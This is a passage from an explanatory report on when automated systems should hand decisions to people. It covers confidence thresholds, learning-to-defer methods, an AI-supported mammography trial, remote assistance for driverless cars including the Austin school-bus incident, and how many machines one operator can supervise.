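Setting the threshold by the number of staff available still implies a cost for each error. If operators are 97 percent accurate, 0.90 is the right threshold only when H/E is 0.07, so that an error costs about 14 times as much as a review. In the example an error costs 50 times as much, so the company should hire more operators. Reviewing another 600 cases a day would cover 42 that the system gets wrong. Operators would make 18 errors on those 600 cases, so the total would fall by 24. This would save 2,400 in error costs and add 1,200 in review costs.

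Each further increase in the threshold catches fewer errors per review. The first 600 reviews contain 168 errors, or about one in four. The next 600 contain one in fourteen, and the 2,000 between thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 contain one in fifty. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains the exact relation behind this pattern, which Chow found in 1970. On a graph of errors against rejections, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the chance that a case at the threshold is wrong. At a threshold of 0.95 that chance is one in twenty, so escalating another hundred cases from just above the threshold would catch about five errors.

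A company that looks only at the error rate of automatic decisions can set the threshold too high. That rate keeps falling up to a threshold of 0.99, but total errors, including the operators' own, are lowest at 0.97, with 118, and rise to 138 at 0.99. Above 0.97, the system hands operators decisions that it would get right more often than they do.

### Learning to defer

So far q has been the same for every case, but an operator who is right 97 percent of the time overall will find some cases much harder than others. Suppose snow half covers a car's camera. The software is 60 percent likely to identify the object ahead, and an operator looking at the same picture is 61 percent likely to. Elsewhere, a police officer is waving traffic through a red light at a junction. The software is 90 percent likely to choose correctly, and the operator, who knows what the gesture means, is 99 percent likely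 to. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would escalate the snowy picture and let the software decide at the junction. If a review is justified only when the operator adds at least two percentage points, both choices are wrong, because the operator adds one in the snow and nine at the junction.

Learning to defer tries to estimate this difference case by case. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag put its training method on a firmer footing in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. The system has a classifier, h, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, r, which equals 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if it does not. If y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer, training aims to minimise the average of

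(1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y]

Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. An error counts the same whether the AI or the human makes it, so the rejector should choose whichever is more likely to be right. This is the cost rule with no penalty for reviews and a value of q that varies by case.

A developer cannot easily train a network on this formula directly. The number of errors changes in jumps, so a slight adjustment to the network usually changes no decisions and gives no clue about which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth formula. They gave the classifier one extra option, "defer", next to the ordinary labels, and converted all the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, in the same way as an ordinary classifier does. The quantity to minimise for each training case is then

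−log(share of the correct label) − [m = y] × log(share of "defer")

For each case, training raises the share of the correct label, and it also raises the share of "defer" if the person answered correctly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's share becomes proportional to its probability of being correct, and the share of "defer" becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right. For the police officer, the software's best answer would get 0.90/1.99, or about 45 percent, and "defer" would get 0.99/1.99, or about 50 percent, so the system defers to the person.

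It would also ask about the snowy picture, though only narrowly, because the formula doesn't count the person's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general version, which adds a fee for each expert and picks the one with the lowest expected error cost plus fee. If the software counts as an expert with no fee, this gives the same answer as the cost rule.

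Montreuil and colleagues also let the system choose what information the expert receives. Extra information is worth providing if it reduces the expected loss from an error by enough to outweigh the burden of obtaining it. For a remote operator, this information might be a recording of the last thirty seconds, which could explain a confusing scene but takes thirty seconds to watch.

They found that one obvious way of training a system to choose both an expert and whether to get extra information can pick the wrong expert. In their example, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while a second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without the information. But a training formula that multiplies the losses for the two choices can favour the second expert, because the 0.90 still counts against the first even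 though the system would never use that option. Their method avoids this by estimating how often each combination of expert and information fails.

All these methods need data on human errors, which companies may not have. The developer needs both the person's answer and the correct answer for the same cases, including cases the system would normally keep. An operations centre's records cover only the cases the system escalated, and often nobody has checked whether the operator was right. If an operator says an object is a bag and the car drives on without incident, that does not prove the answer was correct.

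Learning-to-defer methods can use unrealistic amounts of data. In the comparison by Bary and colleagues, the methods used 50,000 labelled pictures per person for a set of small everyday photographs. The volunteers had labelled only 200 each, so the researchers generated the missing answers from the volunteers' typical mistakes. A trained system is also specific to the people in its data, so a company may have to retrain it when its staff changes.

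Some recent work tries to reduce this burden. According to Bary and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a way to train with many of the human answers missing while also limiting the workload. Strong and colleagues (2025) estimate how a new person will perform from a small sample of that person's answers.

A person's accuracy can also change during a working session. Mou and colleagues address this with a rejector that learns the usual pattern of these changes and considers whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs with simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real volunteers. In the simulation based on a volunteer whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the combined accuracy of person and software rose from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. In the simulation with the smallest gain, it rose from 93.9 to 94.8 percent. Replaying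 the volunteers' real answers gave similar improvements, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest improvement.

The tests on X-rays and hate speech used only simulated people, so we don't yet know how much the method would help a working radiologist or operator. The system can also measure a person's performance only on the cases it escalates, so if it has stopped escalating cases to someone who was making mistakes, it may not detect when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest escalating an occasional case to check.

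### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a simpler way to allocate human attention, with real patients and without modeling each radiologist's mistakes. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, which is a heavy load because breast radiologists are scarce and most of the women have no cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either double reading or a procedure in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

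*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for routing scans to one or two radiologists. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Scans that had no score because of a software failure got the standard double reading. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans that scored 8 or more, could switch on marks showing suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1 percent of scans, and the radiologists were instructed to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

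The table combines their figures with the number of cancers doctors found between screenings, as reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
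| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The readings include those at meetings where two radiologists discussed a difficult scan, and the number of meetings barely changed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, assumes in an interim analysis that a radiologist reads fifty scans an hour. At that pace, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken a radiologist about 970 hours.

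Cancers that appear between screenings matter most for safety, since they include the ones that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The study was designed to check that screening with AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and the result met that standard. The 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses reported by ecancer is a stronger claim than these figures support. The evidence on detection is firmer. Screening caught 80.5 percent of the known cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

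Screening found 76 more cancers, but the number found afterwards fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help show how many of each there were.

The trial gives good evidence that a score can identify the cases where a second person's time is most useful. In the interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7 percent of scans that scored 10 contained 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists found.

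| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If one radiologist missed a tenth of the cancers at every score, and a second caught all the ones the first missed, the second would find one missed cancer per 140 scans that scored 10, but only one per 50,000 scans that scored 7 or less. Real miss rates surely vary by score, but they would have to vary enormously for a second reading of low-scoring scans to be a good use of time.

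The trial had no group that used the routing without the other help, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the routing. The marks on suspicious areas and the scores themselves are likelier causes, since having fewer second readers doesn't in itself explain why radiologists found more cancers. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. A company that copied only the routing rule should expect to save time, but it could not count on the extra detection.

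The trial also did not test a system that decides alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. If the AI system made a confident mistake, a radiologist might still correct it, whereas an unflagged error in a driverless car has no one to correct it. The radiologists often overruled the system. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists called back only 39 percent of the women whose scans it had flagged as the riskiest.

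As a rough estimate from the interim figures, leaving every scan that scored from 1 to 7 to the software would have saved at least 30,464 of the remaining 46,345 readings, about two thirds, but missed the six cancers that radiologists found in those scans. That is one missed cancer for about every 5,000 readings saved, or about a hundred hours of a radiologist's time. Under the cost rule, a health service should automate those scans only if it values finding a cancer at less than a hundred hours of that time. The true trade-off could be worse, because the AI system scores only the images, while radiologists also recall some women for a lump or another symptom they report. Among scans that scored from 1 to 9, about a quarter of the recalls were for such symptoms.

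A cut-off that worked in this trial may not work elsewhere. All the radiologists worked at one centre, most had long experience, and they used one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Even there, the workload differed from the plan, because the developers had calibrated the score to put about a tenth of scans in each group but only 7.2 percent scored 10. This meant less work for the radiologists, but the same error in the other direction would have left them short of second readers.

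Software updates can also shift the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system for reading mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. Both gave a 10 to only about 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings, so the update did little for the cases radiologists had missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on British tests of Google's mammography system, which did well on 115,973 past scans from five screening services. When the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

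## What happens between the request and the answer

When a driverless car needs a review, it sends a request, an operator looks at the scene and answers, and the car's software decides what to do with the answer. The cost rule treats this sequence as one step with a fixed cost. The fullest public account of the sequence comes from seven American companies that replied to questions from Senator Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The other six companies, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, work mainly on passenger vehicles. The companies were describing their own procedures, so the letters are better evidence of how they intend the systems to work than of how well the systems work.

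### From the trigger to the operator

Each company chooses its own triggers. Motional gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. May Mobility's vehicles contact an operator when a manoeuvre they propose might go beyond the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance, a rule that needs no confidence score. Tesla's operators also respond to passengers who ask for help. Waymo has the broadest trigger. According to its letter, its cars contact an operator whenever a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Waymo's operators therefore receive some cases that a confidence threshold would leave to the software.

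The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved its cars' lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6 percent. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how far the total fell.

Before a Motional car requests help, it makes a controlled stop or is already moving very slowly. This fits Hans and Walter's argument that an assistant can help only once a vehicle is stationary. Waymo's cars keep control of the driving while they wait for an answer and continue to make decisions with the information they have. In principle, such a car could send a question as it approached an obstacle and receive the answer before it needed to stop.

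Waymo's system passes each request to a free operator the company has certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Tesla's software also assigns operators to requests, and operators cannot connect to a vehicle whenever they like. Certification should improve the answers, but it also means that a free operator may not be certified to handle a waiting request.

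Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned next move. Motional's operators get the view from the outside cameras and sensors, a description of the situation and the car's proposed plan, but no video or sound from the cabin. Seeing the plan lets operators know what the car will do if they agree to it.

### The answer and the car's own check

Hans and Walter list four forms of remote assistance, taken from earlier work by Brecht and colleagues. In perception modification, the operator corrects the software's picture of the scene, for example by telling it that an object is an empty bag. In collaborative path planning, the software typically proposes routes and the operator chooses one. In waypoint guidance, the operator marks points on the road and the software works out how to drive between them. In trajectory guidance, the operator specifies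 the vehicle's movement in more detail.

A yes-or-no question about the scene is probably the quickest to answer. Approving a plan takes longer, because the operator has to judge the planned movement as well as an object. At Motional, an operator who dislikes the car's plan can suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area.

The car's software checks the operator's answer before acting on it. In one example from Waymo, an operator suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the operator proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. May Mobility's software can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional's car stays where it is and the company may send staff to it.

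Six of the seven companies say that their operators only advise. Tesla's operators can also drive the car as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10. Tesla allows this because a car in a bad position would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or an employee to move it.

Waymo has a tool for a similar problem, when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The company does not count this as remote driving. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, whether it counts would depend on whether the car's software still plans the movement, and a fixed speed and steering angle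 leave the software little to plan.

The table compares the companies. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator. The delay figures come from the companies' letters and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the senator's investigation.

| Company | What operators do | Control from a distance | One-way delay |
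|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 2 mph tool for a stopped car | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | None | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | None | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
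| Aurora | Give information or advice | None | Not given |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car | Direct control up to 10 mph | Not given |

All the companies that describe their records log what operators do. Aurora starts recording when an operator opens the assistance software. May Mobility stores each proposal in the vehicle's log and builds training simulations from sessions that an operator could have handled better. Motional uses human-reviewed plans as training data so that its cars will need less help later. Waymo scores its operators on handling time and correctness, which is the q in the cost rule. It also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The audit confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice, but it covered procedures, so outsiders can't learn from it how often the operators' answers are right.

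### Why delay matters less for advice

A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. With Waymo's median delays, the round trip would take about 300 milliseconds from an American centre and 500 from abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver who braked for a child stepping out would be reacting to an outdated picture. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, the car would travel only 1.3 metres in that time, which helps explain the limit.

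The car still does its own braking and steering, so it does not need the operator's answer in time to prevent a collision. If the car is standing still, a slower connection mostly adds to the wait. Waymo says a car gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the operator takes to look and respond. Using an operator abroad adds only about a fifth of a second to, say, a five-second wait.

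No research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous, as Markey's office correctly notes. But its report concentrates on the connection, which accounts for a small part of the time an answer takes. A cyclist riding at 15 miles an hour covers more than thirty metres while an operator spends five seconds on a question, so advice about a moving scene can be out of date when it arrives, even over a perfect connection. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, and it should discard an answer that has taken too long. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands.

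The car can make that check only for things its software can recognise. It can detect that a cyclist has entered the path an operator suggested. But if an operator is asked to interpret a police officer's gesture, and the officer changes the gesture while the operator is answering, the software may not detect that the answer no longer applies.

### Requests that the car resolves by itself

Waymo says that its cars resolve "a vast majority" of their requests before an operator answers. A car might send a request about a van blocking its lane, for example, and the van might then drive off. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, a machine that escalates gives up the decision, and the review carries a penalty. A Waymo car keeps working on the problem, so an early request causes little delay, and the car can reasonably send one even when it is too confident to justify stopping to wait.

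Several different numbers could describe how much help the cars need. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests in a day, the cars resolve 900 before anyone answers, and operators answer the other 100. A critic could cite the 1,000 requests and the company the 100 answers. Fewer than 100 answers would have changed what a car did, since some would have confirmed its plan and the software might have rejected others. Markey asked companies for the number of sessions and the share that altered the driving plan, but none gave either.

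Staffing depends on the time operators spend on every request they open, so neither the 1,000 requests made nor the 100 answered is the right count. Suppose operators had opened 400 of the other 900 requests and spent five seconds on each before the car moved on. That would take 2,000 seconds, the same as answering 100 requests at twenty seconds each, so half the operators' work would produce no answers. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs. That is fair, but Waymo also tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many operators it needs.

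The share of requests that cars resolve also depends on how quickly operators answer. If the van drives off after ten seconds, an operator who responds in five will have answered the request, but one who takes twenty will find that the car has already resolved it. A company could therefore report that its cars were resolving more requests when its operators had only become slower. The cars may also have resolved some of the 900 requests by going ahead with a wrong decision that an operator would have caught a few seconds later.

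### When a stopped vehicle becomes the hazard

All the companies that describe a fallback rely on the vehicle reaching a safe state without human help. If no operator responds to an Aurora truck, it is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that loses its connection during a support session moves to a safe position or stays in one. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it has just requested.

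The objection is strongest when the operator is helping a vehicle through a place its software cannot handle. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a vehicle that reaches roadworks, calls an operator, and continues with the operator's help. If the connection fails halfway through, the software has to control the vehicle without help in conditions its developers did not design it for. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

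Simply braking in a straight line is a poor fallback. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe. Brettin and colleagues also cite BSI guidance that such a stop would probably carry more than a low risk in many traffic situations. They point out that a minimal risk condition can still carry more risk than society accepts, since the term refers to the state the vehicle reaches, whether or not that state is safe.

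They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an acceptable stop without a connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. An operator could then guide a car into roadworks only if the car could stop safely at any point inside them. This would remove the most dangerous failures, but it would also rule out help in some of the places where the software needs it most. So far they have worked through an example but have not tested the idea on the road. An older method, which they attribute to Diermeyer, Tang, Hoffmann and colleagues, keeps a clear corridor ahead of a remotely driven vehicle so that it always has room to brake.

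A stop can also be safe for the car and its passengers but dangerous for other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public records of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach, where the streets are narrow, and blocked traffic. The city's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and streetcars. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked the road, including a ramp. Cars also stopped in the road during a power cut in San Francisco.

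The most serious recent case followed a mass shooting in Austin around the start of March 2026. A Waymo car had reached a stable, stopped condition, but it was blocking an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that no remote operator had come to help, and that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

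The incidents collected by Tandon and colleagues show which circumstances make a stop harmful. They can't be used to estimate how often stops cause trouble, because they were gathered from press reports, court cases and public hearings. The collection also omits the collisions that stopping prevents, since nobody reports them. Waiting ten seconds on a quiet street does almost no harm. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous at once, because drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. A car stopped in front of a fire station may do no harm for an hour and then hold up a fire engine. If a company assumes that every minute of waiting does the same average harm, its cars will ask operators for help too readily in some places and too rarely in others.

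Moving away is not always the better choice, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a person underneath. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked and hit a child near a school. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the child fell, then got up and walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB says a remote operator called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb. Waymo's letter describes a different default, in which a car that detects a collision is supposed to pull over whether or not an operator has confirmed it. The Santa Monica sequence seems safer because it gave an operator time to find out where the child was before the car moved, although it blocked a lane for longer.

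Operators who can only advise may be unable to clear a road if the software does not move the car. Direct control at low speed would solve that problem, but an operator with a poor view could then drive the car into something. Tesla accepts this risk at limited speeds. When advice fails to get a car moving, the other companies mostly leave it to field staff or, as in Austin, to whoever is nearby.

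### The school bus in Austin

The companies assured Markey in their letters that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Zoox was the most definite, writing that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". One of Waymo's cars had followed a wrong answer and driven past a school bus five weeks before the company sent its letter.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

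An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the car's right. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

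The car stopped and asked about the fact that mattered, and the arrangement failed because the operator's answer was wrong. Markey's office asked whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. The operator worked at a centre in the United States, and the operators without US licences are in the Philippines. Three vehicles passed the bus after the car stopped and before it sent its question, so a picture from before the bus put out its signals would have had to be several seconds old, far more than the usual delay. The NTSB has not said why the operator answered "No". The question had two parts, so the operator could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

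The case shows that a car will not always reject bad advice. Waymo makes the narrower claim that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. Software can compare a suggested path with what the car's sensors detect, as happened with the cyclist. An answer about a fact is harder to check, because the car usually requests help when its own evidence has not settled the question. The check is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions where the car most needs a person's help. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a wrong instruction, which suggests the same weakness.

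A car could still treat an answer as evidence instead of as a ruling. Suppose the software had thought it 80 percent likely that the bus's signals were active, and that operators answer such questions correctly 97 percent of the time. The probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

(0.80 × 0.03) ÷ (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.97) ≈ 0.11

The operator is probably right, but an 11 percent chance of driving past children as they board is far too high. If passing an active bus counts as 100 units of harm and waiting needlessly counts as 1, going ahead has an expected harm of 11 and waiting has one of less than 1. The car should wait and send the question to a second operator. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 0.4 percent, provided that something like a blurred picture had not misled both operators. This rule requires a second review and a longer wait, but that is worthwhile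 for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

The form of the question may matter too. An operator who approves a plan can see that the car is about to drive past a bus, while one asked a yes-or-no question about signals might answer without thinking about what the car will do next.

A software fix that Waymo had introduced two months earlier could not have prevented this error by itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars had been stopping for school buses and then moving off too soon, because the software classified them as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of twelve citations for this between September 25 and November 14, 2025. By November 17 it had updated every affected car so that staying still for an active school bus took priority. But that rule protects children only if the software classifies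 the signals as active, and on East Oltorf Street an operator had told the car they were not.

The NTSB has not explained the case but has since added another incident to it. On March 25, 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Late in 2025, the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when buses pick up and drop off pupils, and the company refused. That limit would have prevented the January error without anyone having to answer a question correctly.

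The NTSB has not published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so 2027 at the earliest. On November 9, 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened its own inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The number of these violations that followed an operator's answer is not public, so the January case shows that a wrong answer can defeat the safeguard, but not how often.

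St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The first such error Waymo found in its own records, on September 22, 2025, had not led to one.

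## How many machines one person can attend to

An operator who has dealt with one machine can turn to the next, so the number of machines one person can serve, called fan-out, depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long an operator then needs to restore it. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) combined the two in a formula for fan-out that later researchers have tested and extended.

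If a machine always asks for help when it needs it, its neglect time is the time it works between requests. If it makes errors without flagging them, its neglect time can end without anyone knowing.

### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich explain neglect time with a simple robot. It travels in the direction the operator sets until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. It may run for minutes in open country, but it soon stops in dense woodland. Neglect time therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, and a company that measures it in easy conditions will overestimate it for hard ones.

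Let NT be the neglect time and IT the interaction time. Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it, so it takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT ÷ (NT + IT). Fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into the whole of the operator's time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a machine works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While it works, the operator can spend a minute with each of ten others and return just as it needs help again, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. A remotely driven car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

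The formula also shows how raising the confidence threshold affects staffing. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 doubled the number of reviews. If a similar change halved the neglect time from ten minutes to five, fan-out would fall from 11 to 6, and the company would need almost twice as many operators.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into instructions. They expect choosing and understanding to take more effort as the number of machines grows. If serving eleven machines raises the interaction time from 1 minute to 1.5, fan-out falls below 8.

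Software can choose which machine the operator looks at next, but it may choose badly. If it shows the operator each machine in turn, one in trouble may have to wait while the operator looks at others that are fine. If it puts the machine that has made the least progress first, a robot with a broken wheel may keep returning to the top of the list even though the best decision is to abandon it.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

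The basic formula assumes that the operator reaches every machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three kinds of delay in the control of drones. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps another drone, or because the operator has not noticed or understood that it has a problem. They count the first delay as part of the interaction time and add the other two as waiting time, WT:

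fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each machine in the example spends half a minute in the queue and another minute in trouble before the operator notices, WT is 1.5 minutes. Fan-out is then 10 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 5, less than half the original figure.

Five such machines would keep an operator busy only 40 percent of the time, since each machine's cycle now lasts 12.5 minutes and takes one minute of the operator's time. The formula counts a machine's waiting time as if it occupied the operator, because a waiting drone is already performing badly and may be in danger. It therefore limits the fleet to the number of machines an operator can keep performing well, which can be much smaller than the number the operator has time to serve. Cummings and Mitchell describe even this lower number as an upper limit, not a prediction.

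To measure the waits, they asked 12 people, nine of whom had flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Each used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a text table, and another showed it as a timeline. A third also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

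Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator dealt with a problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. In these unnoticed cases, a drone typically circled because its operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area with nobody redirecting it. Such lapses made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software, with the smallest drop for the most automated version.

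Unexpectedly, users of the version that suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in fixing predicted busy periods that they neglected the drones' current needs, and long queues formed late in the session. The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version. The researchers also inferred lapses of attention from a lack of on-screen activity, so they may have counted some silent thinking as failure to notice.

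This result needs adapting for operators who answer requests, because an alert should remove most of the time a machine spends unnoticed, which was by far the longest wait in the experiment. The queue should then be the main delay, except after an error that triggers no alert.

### Measuring neglect and interaction times

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured both times by making people leave their robots alone. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the computer locked it for a random period of up to a minute and gave the student another robot to guide or some arithmetic to do. The researchers compared how quickly the robot approached its goal with the fastest it could have done so, both during the neglect and after the student returned. From many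 episodes, they drew one curve for the decline in performance and another for the recovery.

They compared three ways of instructing a robot. A robot steered with a joystick needed almost constant attention. After 30 seconds alone, a robot given one instruction at a time, such as to turn left at the next junction, was making little or no progress, while one following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity.

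Somebody must decide how much decline in performance is acceptable before reading a neglect time from these curves. An operator who tolerates a robot working at 30 percent of capacity can leave it unattended longer than one who insists on 60 percent. A company can therefore report a higher fan-out for the same robots by accepting worse performance.

The researchers repeated the test with eight students and a real robot in a condemned building, using the video game Tetris as the distraction. The waypoint method again withstood neglect better, but its overall advantage shrank because the robot often misjudged its position, which put the waypoints in the wrong place. The robot that took one instruction at a time performed better while it had the operator's attention.

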